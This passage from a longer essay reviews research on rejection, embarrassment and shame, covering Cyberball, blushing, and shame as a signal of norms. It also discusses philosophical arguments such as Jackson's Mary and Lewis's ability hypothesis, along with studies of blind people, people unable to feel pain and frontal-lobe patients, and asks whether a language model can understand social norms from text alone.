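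Leary, Tambor and colleagues tested whether rejection lowers self-esteem in *Self-Esteem as an Interpersonal Monitor* (1995). They told some participants that the other members of a group had not chosen them, and told others that they had been left out by chance. All of them missed the same group activity, but only those who thought the others had passed them over felt worse about themselves. In 2003, Leary and other colleagues studied people who claimed not to care what others thought of them. Disapproval lowered their self-esteem as much as it did anyone else's.

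The gauge theory explains such momentary changes better than it explains lasting levels. Some people think badly of themselves for years although their friends and families clearly love them, so their self-esteem is not an accurate gauge of how accepted they are. Self-esteem may also measure more than acceptance. Mahadevan and colleagues (2016) found that it rose with both people's status and how much others included them.

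Much of the experimental work on exclusion uses a game called Cyberball. The participant throws a ball on a computer screen to two other players. She believes they are real people somewhere else, but a program controls them. In the exclusion condition, they throw her the ball a few times and then throw it only to each other. In *Cyberostracism* (2000), Williams, Cheung and Choi ran a game of this kind over the internet with 1,486 people from 62 countries. The fewer throws people received, the worse they felt. In a second experiment, people the other players had ignored were more likely to go along with a new group's wrong answers in a perception task. This connects exclusion to norms, since it suggests that people who have just lost standing become readier to copy those around them, even strangers who are wrong.

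People feel hurt by exclusion even when hardly anything is at stake. Zadro, Williams and Richardson (2004) told some participants in a ball-tossing game that they were playing against a computer, and exclusion lowered their self-esteem and sense of belonging about as much as it did for people who believed the other players were human. Van Beest and Williams (2006) arranged the game so that players lost money each time they received the ball, and exclusion still hurt. Under the pricing rule, a few strangers' refusal to throw a cartoon ball should not hurt at all. Like a smoke detector that goes off over burnt toast, a quick alarm with many false positives makes sense if missing a real exclusion is much worse than worrying about a harmless one. But these findings are mostly based on what people reported straight after the game, and the feelings usually fade soon afterwards.

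Embarrassment also affects the body. In an experiment Harris describes in American Scientist, she and her colleagues had people sing "The Star-Spangled Banner" and then watch the recording with three strangers. As they sat still and watched, their systolic blood pressure rose by an average of 16 millimetres of mercury. Leary and colleagues had students sing the sentimental song "Feelings". Those who could then let the experimenter know how embarrassed they were soon felt no worse than people who had not sung, while those who couldn't stayed embarrassed. It seems hard for people to stop feeling embarrassed until they have acknowledged what happened.

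### Whether rejection is a kind of pain

People describe rejection in the words they use for injuries, and some researchers think this is more than a metaphor. In *Does Rejection Hurt?* (2003), Eisenberger, Lieberman and Williams scanned the brains of 13 people during Cyberball. Being left out of the game raised activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the brain's midline that is also active when people find physical pain distressing. The people who felt worst showed the largest increase. The researchers concluded that social attachment had evolved to use an older system for pain. Kross and colleagues (2011) scanned 40 people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up. Looking at a photograph of the former partner and feeling painful heat on the arm both activated areas involved in the sensory side of pain.

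Later work makes a simple overlap unlikely. The cingulate region becomes active in many tasks unrelated to pain, and Somerville, Heatherton and Kelley (2006) found that it responded to surprising feedback, whether or not it was a rejection. Exclusion in Cyberball is also surprising. Meta-analyses of Cyberball scans, including one by Cacioppo and colleagues (2013), did not find reliable activity in this region.

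Woo and colleagues (2014), a team that included Kross, then looked at the fine pattern of activity instead of its overall level. Each small block of tissue that a scanner measures contains many neurons, so two experiences can raise activity in the same region through different cells. The team trained one classifier to recognise painful heat and another to recognise the photograph of the former partner. Each worked well on its own task but failed on the other, even inside the regions where the earlier studies had found an overlap.

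The dispute is about whether rejection and physical pain share a mechanism in the brain. Rejection may hurt as much as a burn even if it produces a different pattern of brain activity. But the analogy with pain had supported the idea that people learn from social costs as they do from a hot stove, through an existing system that makes them recoil. If rejection and pain don't share that system, researchers have to show separately that rejection changes later behavior, as Williams and colleagues did with their conformity task.

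Text can set off this alarm as well. If the host's sister writes to the guest that nobody at the table wants to see him again, his stomach will drop as he reads. He may even learn from a letter about a rejection he would not have noticed in person. The alarm goes off because the message is about him. A reader who learns that some other guest was dropped may sympathize, but she has no reason to check on her own friendships. A language model learns from text that contains a vast number of rejections, almost none of them its own.

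### Showing that one minds

Embarrassment is also visible. Harris points out that others may see a person's blush before he feels it, because he usually notices it by the warmth in his face, which rises more slowly than the blood flow that causes the redness. In an experiment she describes, people watched a film of a man knocking over a tall display of toilet paper in a shop. They liked him more when he looked embarrassed, whether or not he rebuilt the display.

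Feinberg, Willer and Keltner (2011), in *Flustered and Faithful*, argue that embarrassment helps repair the damage from a blunder and is also evidence that the person cares about others in general. To test this, they first filmed 57 students telling an embarrassing story about themselves, then gave each student ten raffle tickets to divide with a stranger. Students who looked more embarrassed gave away more tickets, even after the researchers allowed for how embarrassing the stories were. The correlation was 0.27, so visible embarrassment accounted for about 7% of the variation in generosity. Among 38 other people, those who said they embarrassed easily also gave more, with a correlation of 0.38.

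When 94 students watched either the most or the least embarrassed storytellers, they rated the most embarrassed as more cooperative and trustworthy, at 4.74 against 4.06 on a seven-point scale. The difference was smaller with photographs, where a woman with an embarrassed expression scored 4.69, compared with 4.52 for a proud expression and 4.38 for a neutral one. Feinberg and colleagues then used a game with real stakes, in which one player chooses how much money to give another, the experimenter triples it, and the second player chooses how much to return. People were willing to entrust more to a partner who looked embarrassed.

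The usual explanation for why people trust a facial expression is that it is not easy to produce at will. If selfish people could blush on demand, they would, and observers would soon stop paying attention. Yet the women in the photographs were actors, posing under the direction of experts on facial expression, and they still got the benefit. This suggests that a posed expression can work at least on strangers who have only a picture to go by. The Psychologist lists whether people can profit from feigned embarrassment among the questions that the research left open.

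Showing embarrassment can also count against a person. In another experiment that Harris describes, women played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the researchers secretly told one of each pair to defect in a certain round. The more these women blushed as they defected, the less trustworthy their partners found them, perhaps because the blush suggested they knew they were doing wrong. A woman who dropped her papers while asking students to volunteer for a study recruited the most volunteers when she was mildly embarrassed, and fewer when she was calm or so flustered that she ran out. A blush helps most when the lapse was an accident and looks unlikely to happen again.

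A letter is a weaker signal of this kind. The host may believe the guest who writes that he was mortified, but the guest could have written the same words without feeling anything. Apologies by AI systems have the same problem. A letter is somewhat more credible if it comes with a sacrifice, and embarrassed people do seem willing to make one. In an early experiment, people who had just acted out a childish tantrum in front of an onlooker agreed to help that onlooker with questionnaires for about 15 days on average, compared with 9 for those who had not embarrassed themselves.

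### Learning a norm from someone else's shame

Onlookers also learn from a display of shame. In *Shame Broadcasts Social Norms*, Schaumberg and Skowronek (2022) tested whether people infer a norm from seeing someone ashamed. They used workplace behaviour that might be fine in one company and frowned on in another, rather than acts that everyone already condemns. Examples were getting a colleague's help with a report and challenging a supervisor in a meeting.

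In the first study, 190 people read what an employee had done and saw a photograph of his face. They rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how strongly the company discouraged the behaviour. The average rating was 1.84 when he looked neutral, 3.13 when he looked angry and 3.40 when he looked ashamed. They were also least inclined to do the same thing when he looked ashamed.

The next study used words instead of faces. Participants saw a survey in which an employee had supposedly ticked how he would feel if he did something, from options such as "ashamed", "sad" or "proud". "Ashamed" raised the rating by 1.10 points compared with "neutral". A third study used the same survey with pictures of faces, and the ashamed face raised the rating by 0.97 points. So people drew about as strong a conclusion from reading that someone would be ashamed as from seeing an ashamed face. The ashamed face also had a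 larger effect than an embarrassed one, which fits the view that people see shame as a sign of a more serious breach.

*Expressions of shame tell other people how (not) to behave* (Young, 2022) tested whether seeing someone look ashamed changes what people do. In a rhyming contest, the winner got a bonus of 25 cents and everyone else got 15 cents. Each of 953 participants watched a video of an earlier player who had used a "rhyme booster" and won. Among those who saw the player look neutral, 48% chose to use the booster too, compared with 37% of those who saw the player look ashamed. All the participants in these studies lived in the United States, and Young notes that in one study a substantial minority mistook the ashamed expression for sadness.

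Of the results for the three functions, this one is the clearest for comparing text with experience. The observers learned the norm from someone else's discomfort without suffering any themselves, even when that discomfort was conveyed only in words. There is less evidence that words alone affect conduct, because the studies that relied on words only asked people what they would do, and every experiment with money at stake showed participants a person's expression. Forum confessions and letters to advice columns contain many statements like the survey answers, so they give a language model material for the same inference.

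### When shame misfires

Social costs often fail to teach the right lesson, so suffering them doesn't give people a clear advantage over readers. The theory that treats shame as a useful forecast also predicts that people will hide their behavior. In the kitchen example, the guest can avoid the expected cost of 2.7 by keeping quiet, but he can also make his friends promise not to repeat the joke. If that lowers the chance of discovery from 0.3 to 0.2, the expected cost falls to 1.8, and telling the joke is worthwhile again. Sznycer and colleagues give the more serious example of an unfaithful spouse who feels shame without guilt and carries on the affair in secret. The spouse has learned what other people think of infidelity, and uses that knowledge to hide the affair.

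Some people respond to shame with anger. Sznycer and colleagues suggest that they use threats to bargain for better treatment once others no longer offer it freely. Attributional theorists see the same anger as a sign that shame is harmful in itself, and note that shame often goes with anxiety and depression. The 2016 paper replies that devaluation, or the prospect of it, may cause the anxiety and depression. Under either account, a guest who angrily tells everyone that the host has no sense of humour is unlikely to behave better at the next party.

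People are also ashamed of things that hardly anyone holds against them. In the Hawaiian study, participants expected to feel more shame about a face disfigured in an accident (5.14) than about poor table manners (4.74), but the audience group held the poor manners against someone far more (4.28) than the disfigurement (1.59). Participants also expected to feel strong shame if everyone learned that their spouse had cheated on them (5.52), although the audience thought hardly any worse of such a person (1.97). The audience may have been too polite to admit that they would avoid someone with a damaged face, in which case the shame is a reasonably accurate prediction of unfair treatment. If they meant what they said, the prediction is badly wrong. Either way, the shame doesn't point to anything that the person should have done differently.

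People also vary a great deal in how strongly they react to social costs. The 2018 paper describes people with psychopathy as giving very little weight to others' disapproval and people with social anxiety as giving it far too much. Someone with psychopathy would learn almost nothing from the silence at the dinner, while someone with social anxiety might stay at home for a month after it. Even when the feeling fits the situation, it can lead to the wrong response. Leroux and colleagues point out that someone who starts to apologise before anyone has noticed the offence reveals it.

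A sanction also rarely comes with an explanation. When the table goes quiet, the guest knows that he has done something wrong, but the silence fits several rules. He may decide never to joke about divorce, or never to joke about a host in front of her friends, or that this host is still too upset. He may even decide that he is not funny and should stop telling jokes. Each conclusion would lead him to behave differently at the next dinner, and he may never find out which was right because he may never repeat the joke. The reader, who knows what the host told her sister, is more likely to pick the correct one.

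## Whether one must have felt shame to understand it

Philosophers have long argued about a scientist who knows every physical fact about colour but has never seen any. A scholar who has read everything about shame but never felt it raises the same problem. Studies of people who cannot see colour or feel pain suggest that such a scholar could predict other people's shame fairly well, and perhaps sympathise with it, without knowing what it feels like. But the people in those studies could draw on other experiences, so the results are weaker evidence about a learner that may have had no experiences at all.

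### From colour to shame

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room, studying colour vision through a black-and-white television. She has all the physical information about what happens when people see a ripe tomato or the sky. Jackson thought it obvious that she would learn something when she left the room and saw something red. He concluded that there is more to know than physical information, and that physicalism, the view that everything is physical, is therefore false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in *Qualia*, cites a survey in which 82% of respondents said that Mary in her room would not know what it is like to see red. Jackson later gave up the argument, and in *Postscript on Qualia* he holds that someone could in principle deduce the redness of red things from enough facts about our physical world.

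In 1958, Herbert Feigl had described a case closer to shame. A Martian without feelings of compassion or piety watches people commemorate the armistice. Feigl assumed that the Martian could predict everything they did and said, but he thought it would still lack the imagery and empathy that come from having had such feelings. Because the Martian's predictions are perfect by assumption, no test of prediction could tell it apart from a mourner. Tests of how well language models predict appropriateness ratings have the same limitation.

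Suppose, then, that a scholar has read every text about shame and has never felt any. An argument about her runs as follows.

1. Before she first feels shame, she knows everything about it that text can tell.
2. When she first feels shame, she learns something.
3. A person needs what she learns in order to understand social norms.

If all three premises are true, nobody can fully understand norms from text alone. Unlike Jackson's argument, this one does not challenge physicalism, because a physicalist can accept every premise as long as the scholar does not learn a non-physical fact.

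### What the scholar knows from reading

We can stipulate the first premise, but the scholar's reading differs from Mary's. Jackson allowed Mary only physical information, which excludes anything people can express only by describing how an experience feels. In the scholar's library, thousands of people describe hot faces, sleepless nights and wanting to disappear, so in this respect she is better prepared for shame than Mary is for red. She also knows everything that text could in principle convey. People seldom write about details such as raised eyebrows, so she knows more than any actual reader, including a language model trained on every existing text.

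Daniel Dennett argued that a Mary who really knew everything physical could work out what red looks like, and that if someone showed her a blue banana as a trick, she would notice it was the wrong colour. The scholar might similarly recognise shame the first time a table fell silent after her joke, when she noticed her face getting hot and her wish to leave. But she would be identifying the feeling by the causes and effects she had read about. Recognising it this way does not show that she knew beforehand how it would feel.

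It is also hard to imagine a human in her position. Critics of Jackson noted that Mary could still have some colour experiences in a black-and-white room, and his defenders replied by supposing that she was born unable to see colour and gained the ability later. The scholar's case needs a similar change, since anyone who grew up among other people would have felt shame long before she could read a book about it. A language model fits the role more naturally, unless it has feelings of its own, which is a separate question.

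### What she gains from feeling it

The best-known reply to Jackson comes from David Lewis, who agreed that Mary gains something but denied that it is information. In *Postscript to "Mad Pain and Martian Pain"* (1983), Lewis used the example of Vegemite, a yeast-based spread. Lessons in chemistry and physiology cannot teach anyone what it tastes like. Lewis thought this is because such knowledge is a set of abilities, which lessons do not impart. Someone who has eaten Vegemite can recognise the taste, imagine it, and predict her own behaviour, such as whether she would eat a second helping of Vegemite ice cream. In *What Experience Teaches* (1988), Lewis also included the ability to remember the experience.

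He illustrated the idea with a machine that has two parts. One part stores what people tell it, reasons with it and answers questions. The other makes a template of any pattern it is exposed to and uses the template to recognise the pattern later. Such a machine could have a complete description of a pattern but no template for it, because neither part turns descriptions into templates. When the machine is exposed to the pattern, it makes a template and can then recognise the pattern, but it gains no new information.

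On this account, the dinner guest can now tell when shame is starting, remember it, and imagine it at the next party. The ability that matters most for norms is predicting his own behaviour, for example whether he could face the host the next morning. The scholar can learn from her library what most people do after a humiliation, and perhaps what people of her age and temperament do, but not what she does herself. The advantage of experience is limited, though, since a friend who had watched her for years might predict her reaction just as well.

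Critics reply that a person can have the abilities without the knowledge, or the reverse. The philosopher Earl Conee imagined a woman, Martha, who is very good at visualising a shade that lies between two shades she has seen. Someone tells her that cherry red is midway between burgundy and fire red. She can now imagine cherry red, but until she imagines it, she does not know what it is like to see it. Conversely, a person who could not imagine colours at all would still know what green is like while staring at something green. Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson object that knowing how to imagine red is itself knowledge of a fact, namely that a certain way is a way to imagine it.

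Conee thought that Mary gains a third kind of knowledge, acquaintance, which is being aware of something in the most direct way possible. She could have known every fact about red before seeing it and still not have been acquainted with it. In *What Acquaintance Teaches*, Grzankowski and Tye argue that Mary knows what it is like to see red only if the facts she knows are connected in the right way to her acquaintance with red.

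The scholar would not learn much about other people from acquaintance alone, and reading can teach people something about shame that feeling it does not. In an example from Martine Nida-Rümelin, Marianna moves from a black-and-white room to one with coloured furniture and abstract paintings, but nothing whose usual colour she knows from her studies. She is now acquainted with blue, but she may still wonder which of her new colours other people see when they look at the sky. A boy who goes hot and wants to hide when his classmates laugh could be in a similar position. He knows the feeling, but he may think he is the only one who has it until he reads a novel in which someone else does.

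All these replies grant that the scholar gains something, so none of them refutes the second premise. Whether she gains a fact or an ability matters a great deal for physicalism but less for learning norms. If Lewis is right, though, a learner who acquired the same abilities another way would be missing nothing.

### Knowledge that comes in grades

People do seem to acquire some of these abilities in other ways. Cath (2024), in *Knowing What It Is Like*, starts from a conflict in how people talk. They say that nobody can know what war is like without having been there, yet they read soldiers' memoirs to find out what it is like. Cath resolves the conflict by distinguishing three grades of knowledge:

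- **Gold.** A veteran knows how going to war feels, and her idea of the feeling comes from attending to her own experience of it.
- **Silver.** An ambulance officer has never been to war, but she has treated people in shock and seen terrible injuries. When she reads a veteran's memoir, she can use those memories to imagine the parts of war that resemble them.
- **Bronze.** Another reader knows many true statements about how war feels but has nothing similar to connect them with.

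Testimony can pass on bronze knowledge directly. It cannot pass on silver knowledge, but it can tell a reader which memories to draw on and how to adjust them. Cath also thinks silver knowledge can sometimes be better than gold, because someone with good material to work from may imagine an experience more accurately than someone who had it but remembers it badly.

A very simple experience, such as seeing red, may have no parts in common with any other, and then no other experience would help a person imagine it. Shame seems different, because it involves a poor opinion of oneself, the thought of other people watching, a hot face and a wish to hide, and a person could have experienced most of these separately. Someone who had felt disappointed in herself and had felt exposed on stage would have a good start on imagining shame. So if the scholar has had other feelings, she can expect to get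 closer to shame by reading than Mary can to red.

### Costs that one cannot assess in advance

The philosopher L. A. Paul holds that description has stricter limits, and that they affect how people can choose. In *Précis of "Transformative Experience"*, Paul (2019) asks the reader to imagine that Dracula offers to turn her into a vampire. Her friends who have accepted say that they love it, but that nobody can understand a vampire's life without becoming one. An experience is epistemically transformative if a person has to have it to know what it is like, and personally transformative if it changes what she cares about most or how she sees herself. Paul calls an experience transformative only if it is both, and her main real example is having a first child. A person cannot make this choice by comparing what her life would be like with and without a child, because she does not know what life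 with a child is like. Nor can she rely on her present preferences, since the child may change them.

A first experience of shame would be epistemically transformative for the scholar. For most people a single awkward dinner is not personally transformative, although public disgrace might be. If the scholar were deciding whether to risk a joke, Paul's argument would apply to how bad the shame would feel. It would not apply in the same way to the loss of the host's good opinion, which she could estimate from what has happened to other people. The rule that Sznycer and colleagues use for weighing such a risk needs only that estimate. She could therefore choose well by the rule's standard, but she would leave out how unpleasant the shame would feel, which is also bad for her.

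She could also try to estimate the unpleasantness from what others report. If nearly everyone who has felt deep shame would give up a great deal to avoid feeling it again, she has a good reason to avoid it too. *Expecting the Unexpected*, a reply to Paul, argues that the newness of an experience poses no special problem for decision theory, and that the real difficulties come from problems decision theorists already knew about. *Transformative Experiences and the Equivocation Objection* uses the grades of knowledge to argue that only the highest grade requires having had the experience, and that a rational choice may need only a lower one. These replies are convincing for ordinary shame, which resembles other feelings and which many people have described. They are less convincing for an experience that would change what the person wants, but there the difficulty concerns her motives as well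 as her knowledge.

### What people born blind know about colour

The third premise is that a person needs to have felt shame to understand norms. "Understand" could mean being able to predict who will feel ashamed and how they will act, knowing what their shame is like, or sympathising with them, which involves being moved by how they feel. Feigl's Martian could do only the first. Researchers can't raise a child without shame to see which of these she would learn, but some people grow up without another experience that most people have.

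Blind people learn more about colour than John Locke expected. He thought that a blind man who learned that marigolds are yellow might take "yellow" to be the name of their texture. But adults blind from birth know that orange is close to red and far from blue, and young blind children already understand that people can perceive colours only with their eyes. Blind people also share some of sighted people's associations with colours. Barilari, de Heering and colleagues (2018), in *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?*, found that early-blind people judge red to be heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people do.

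In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) looked for the limits of this knowledge. They gave 20 people born blind and 20 sighted people cards with the names of 30 animals and asked them to sort the animals into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers calculated how often each group put the two in the same pile. The two groups' results correlated at 0.81 for shape and 0.77 for texture, but only 0.35 for colour. When sorting by colour, sighted people consistently put polar bears with sheep and swans, and pigs with flamingos, but the blind group's piles showed no such pattern.

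The researchers also measured how easily sighted people put each feature into words, using an index that is higher when people use fewer words and agree on them. Colour scored 0.47, texture 0.17 and shape 0.11. Blind people did worst on colour, though they should have done best on it if they mainly remembered what others had told them. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people mostly infer an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is. Someone who knows that robins are birds can work out that they have wings and feathers, but knowing that an animal is a bear isn't enough to work out that it is white. Even when sorting by colour, the blind group tended to put related species together (a correlation of 0.21 with evolutionary relatedness), which the sighted group did not (0.03).

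Blind people also differed from sighted people on finer points. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* notes that both groups knew elephants and rhinos are larger than bears and cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. In an earlier experiment, blind people who correctly said that bananas are yellow were still less likely than sighted people to consider colour when judging which objects are similar. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2020) found a possible basis for the difference in the brain. One region in the left temporal lobe supported knowledge of objects' colours in both blind and sighted people, while other regions did so only in the sighted.

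The same pattern may hold for shame. A reader can work out much of what causes it from things such as what an act suggests about a person and who saw it. Someone who knows why people resent a mean joke about a divorce can infer that they would resent one about a bankruptcy. Other standards cannot be inferred from anything else about a society, so a reader has to find them stated, as with the colour of a bear. This may be part of why language models are poor at describing how norms differ between countries.

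These results concern facts about colour. None of them suggests that people born blind know what red looks like, so they count against the third premise only if understanding a norm means being able to predict what people will think and feel.

### Judging a pain one has never felt

Shame is more like pain than like colour, since it is unpleasant and other people can sympathise with it. Danziger and colleagues (2006) asked people born unable to feel physical pain to judge how much pain others would be in. They rated the pain in situations described in words about the same as other people did, and they recognised pain in facial expressions about as well. But when they watched videos of accidents that did not show the victim's reaction, they gave lower and more variable ratings and felt less distress. Those with more emotional empathy judged the pain to be greater, whereas empathy made no such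 difference in the comparison group.

These findings separate the senses of understanding quite well. People who had never felt pain could predict it from a description or a face. They did worse when they had to imagine the pain from seeing a finger caught in a door. Many were also moved by other people's pain, although they had no pain of their own to remember.

Later brain scans gave a similar result. According to *Walking a fine line*, a review of research on empathy in doctors, Danziger and colleagues found that seeing someone else in pain activated the anterior insula and part of the cingulate cortex both in people who cannot feel pain and in people who can. But *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* notes that people who cannot feel pain also used additional prefrontal areas, so they may have reasoned their way to the other person's state.

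Other researchers have tried to block people's own pain temporarily. The hypnosis study found that people who felt less pain also had weaker brain responses to pain in others. But *Placebo Analgesia Does Not Reduce Empathy for Naturalistic Depictions of Others' Pain* found that giving 45 people a sham painkilling gel on the right hand did not reduce their empathy, or the related brain activity, when they saw pictures of injured right hands. It therefore remains unclear how much people rely on their own pain when they respond to someone else's.

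The language models that Rai and colleagues tested did not consistently expect too little shame, as we would predict if lacking an experience always led to underrating it in others. But the models worked from written descriptions, and people born unable to feel pain also judged others' pain well under that condition.

### The objection from borrowed experience

All of these people had other experiences to draw on. Someone who cannot feel pain has still been frightened, sick and sad, and can think of an injury as bad in the same way. People born blind know from sound and touch what it is to perceive something. In Cath's terms, they may have silver knowledge of what they are missing, or at least something to build it from. These studies therefore show that other experiences can partly make up for a missing one, but not that words can do so for a learner that has never experienced anything.

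The most serious objection to learning about social costs from text alone is that one must have felt shame to understand it. A writer who says that her stomach dropped is relying on readers to remember a time when theirs did, because the phrase doesn't fully describe shame. Paul makes this point about poetry and metaphor, which can suggest what an experience is like only to readers who have had experiences of the right sort. On this view, people who read a confession in a forum supply part of what they learn from it themselves, and a language model gets only the part on the page.

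Readers certainly bring feelings to such texts. In *Your Flaws Are My Pain*, Krach, Cohrs and colleagues (2011) asked 619 people, most of them students, to read short descriptions of someone in an awkward situation. For each description, the readers rated from 1 to 7 how embarrassed the person in the story would feel, and then how embarrassed they felt for that person. The situations differed in whether the person had acted on purpose and whether they realised anything was wrong.

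| Situation | Example | Embarrassment readers attributed to the person | Readers' own embarrassment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident, person aware | Stumbling during a speech | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Accident, person unaware | Toilet paper hanging from a back pocket | 2.35 | 3.86 |
| On purpose, person aware | Belching in an expensive restaurant | 2.11 | 3.73 |
| On purpose, person unaware | Praising oneself at length in a speech | 1.39 | 3.28 |
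| Neutral | Ordinary, appropriate behaviour | 1.05 | 1.02 |

So a few sentences can make people feel embarrassed for a fictional stranger. Readers who scored higher on an empathy questionnaire felt more of this embarrassment, although the correlations were modest, at 0.16 to 0.28. In a second study, 32 people looked at drawings of similar scenes in a brain scanner. Embarrassing scenes produced more activity than neutral ones in the anterior cingulate cortex and the left anterior insula, and the increase was larger in people with more empathy. Krach and colleagues describe the feeling as a kind of social pain, but, as with rejection, activity in these regions is weak evidence that two feelings are the same.

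The ratings support only part of the objection. They show that readers respond to reports of embarrassment with a feeling of their own, which a language model may not do. But the readers did not assume that the other person felt the same way. They were quite embarrassed for the man with toilet paper in his pocket, yet judged that he felt little embarrassment. Assuming that he felt as they did would have misled them, so they had to work out what he knew, which any reader can learn from a description of the scene. Every participant had also presumably been embarrassed before, so the study does not show how someone who never had been would have answered.

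### How much the structure of language can carry

A defender of learning from text can reply that people also write down the experience that readers draw on to interpret a text. One person writes only that the table went quiet, but others describe how much such a silence hurts, what they did afterwards and which later humiliation was worse. From enough of these accounts, a model could learn how shame relates to embarrassment, to guilt and to the events that cause each of them. It could then use what others wrote to fill in what a particular writer left out, without any memory of being ashamed.

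Research on colour gives this reply some support. Language models trained only on text can reproduce much of how people arrange colours, such as placing red nearer to orange than to green. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) compared 19 people born blind, 59 sighted people and a text-only version of GPT-4 on a less familiar question, how many colours various objects were likely to have. Being colourful makes some objects more useful, such as a book of fairy tales, but not others, such as an instruction manual. The judgements of individual blind people correlated on average at 0.59 with the average of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's judgements correlated at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted people.

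The blind participants explained their answers in terms of what the maker wanted, for instance that bright colours hold a child's attention. Sighted participants more often mentioned books they owned. GPT-4 also wrote that colourful pictures make stories more engaging, but it justified its answer about instruction manuals by referring to "most I've seen", although it had never seen any. A model trained on text by people who have seen manuals learns to write as they do, so a model's account of how shame feels is not good evidence that it has felt shame.

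The correlations show that language carries a good deal of structure, but also that some is missing or distorted. The same may be true of social feelings, since the models that Rai and colleagues tested associated guilt with shame more closely than people do. Better models might correct such errors. That would be enough for predicting shame, but it may not be enough for knowing what shame is like. Marianna could learn exactly how all the colours relate to each other and still not know which of them other people see in the sky. Similarly, a model could represent exactly how shame relates to other social feelings, but if Conee is right about acquaintance, it would still not be acquainted with shame itself.

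On Lewis's view, whether a language model can understand shame without having felt it depends on what the model can do. It can recognise shame in a description and predict what an ashamed person will do, but it could not recognise shame in itself unless it had some. Imagining shame, in Lewis's sense, may also take more than describing it convincingly. The model resembles the half of Lewis's machine that stores information and answers questions.

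The third premise is therefore doubtful if understanding a norm means predicting how people will react, but true more or less by definition if it means knowing how it feels to break one. The guest might want either kind from someone he talks to after the dinner. He needs someone who can predict the host's reaction if he is asking whether to ring her tomorrow, but he may prefer someone who has been through something similar if he wants sympathy.

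Even then, having felt something does not guarantee sympathy for others who feel it. *Chronic Pain Modulates Empathic Responses in People with Spinal Cord Injury* found that people with such injuries scored lower than healthy people on empathic concern and on taking another person's perspective, and that those in chronic pain were less inclined to help. The injury itself may explain some of this, because it cuts off sensations that could play a part in empathy. But people in constant pain know what pain is like, and on this evidence that knowledge did not make them kinder to others who were suffering.

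## Knowing a norm without being moved by it

Some people with damage to the front of the brain can describe what others expect of them and the consequences of ignoring it, but still ruin their jobs and marriages. The neurologist Antonio Damasio attributed this to the loss of somatic markers, the bodily feelings people come to associate with an option after being penalized for it. These cases are good evidence that knowing a norm is not enough to motivate someone to follow it, but weaker evidence that what these patients lack is a bodily feeling. People whose nerves no longer carry such feelings perform normally on the tests given to these patients, and language models do better than most people on the best known of those tests.

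### A patient who knew the answers

In the 1970s, surgeons removed a benign tumour from above the eye sockets of an accountant in his thirties, known in the medical literature as E.V.R. In the operation he also lost much of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the lower middle part of the frontal lobes. He had been a reliable employee and a family man. Afterwards his intelligence scores were still well above average, but he lost one job after another and went bankrupt in a business venture with a disreputable partner. His marriage ended, he remarried against advice, and that marriage ended too. He could take two hours to get ready for work and compare restaurants at length without choosing one.

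In 1991, Jeffrey Saver and Damasio used five tests of social reasoning to check whether E.V.R. had forgotten how people treat each other. He had to think of different ways to handle an awkward situation, foresee the consequences of an act, plan the steps towards a social goal, predict how a cartoon about people would continue, and reason about moral dilemmas. He did as well as healthy people or better on all five. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio calls him Elliot and describes him listing plenty of sensible options for one situation, then remarking that he still wouldn't know what to do.

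That remark points to a gap in the tests, which described situations in words, gave him time to think, and never made him choose an option and face the consequences. If someone had read him the story of the dinner party, he could presumably have said why the joke about the divorce was a mistake and how the host would take it. But his answer would not have shown what he would do at the table.

But E.V.R. is an imperfect example of someone who knows norms and ignores them, because many of his failures were imprudent rather than rude or dishonest. Choosing a bad business partner or dithering over restaurants breaks no social norm. Patients injured as adults usually hurt themselves more than other people. His case shows that a person can reason well about social life and still manage his own life badly, possibly because he has trouble turning knowledge of any kind into decisions.

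### Injuries in the first months of life

E.V.R. had also had more than thirty years to learn from other people's reactions before his operation. In 1999, a University of Iowa team that included Damasio described two adults who had not had that time. One was 15 months old when a vehicle ran over her, and the other was three months old when surgeons removed a tumour from his right frontal lobe. Both seemed to recover fully and grew up in stable homes with attentive, educated parents. Their brothers and sisters turned out well.

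From the age of three, the girl hardly responded to punishment. She later stole from her family and from shops, lied constantly, had no friends, and was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. The boy's difficulties were milder until he left school. As an adult he ran up large debts, stole clumsily and sometimes assaulted people. Neither showed guilt. They scored normally on most tests of intelligence and memory, but unlike E.V.R. they did badly on social reasoning. They could think of few ways to settle a conflict between people, and they approached moral dilemmas mainly by asking how to avoid punishment, as children of about ten do.

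These two cases show that instruction and good examples are not always sufficient for an intelligent child to learn norms. Two cases are too few to show how often such an injury has this result, and the cases that reach the journals are likely to be the bad ones, because a child who had the same injury and grew up considerate would have had little reason to see a neurologist about it. The team knew of only two other patients with early frontal damage, and both had also behaved badly all their lives.

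Their injuries did more than stop the two from feeling bad when they broke rules they had been told. Both failed a puzzle that requires planning several moves ahead, and the woman did badly on a card-sorting task in which the player has to work out a rule from being told "right" or "wrong". Neither had realistic plans for the future, and the man ate frozen food without cooking it. They may have been as unable to learn from rewards as from punishments, or unable to connect an act with a result that comes weeks later. Their behaviour must also have limited their chances to learn norms, because a child without friends misses most of the teasing, quarrels and gossip from which other children learn.

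The two cases suggest only that children learn norms through brain systems that also handle reward, punishment and planning, and that explaining the rules to them does not easily make up for damage to those systems. The cases do not show that knowing norms depends on feeling the penalties, and language models acquire a good deal of this knowledge without frontal lobes.

The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes a later group study in which researchers gave 50 hypothetical scenarios to patients with damage to this region. Those injured before the age of five most often approved of selfish acts such as harming an annoying boss. People injured later in childhood approved less often, and people injured as adults approved about as rarely as healthy people. Most of the patients with early injuries would still have lied to protect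 someone from harm, so they were not indifferent to others. They judged poorly when another person's welfare conflicted with their own interests.

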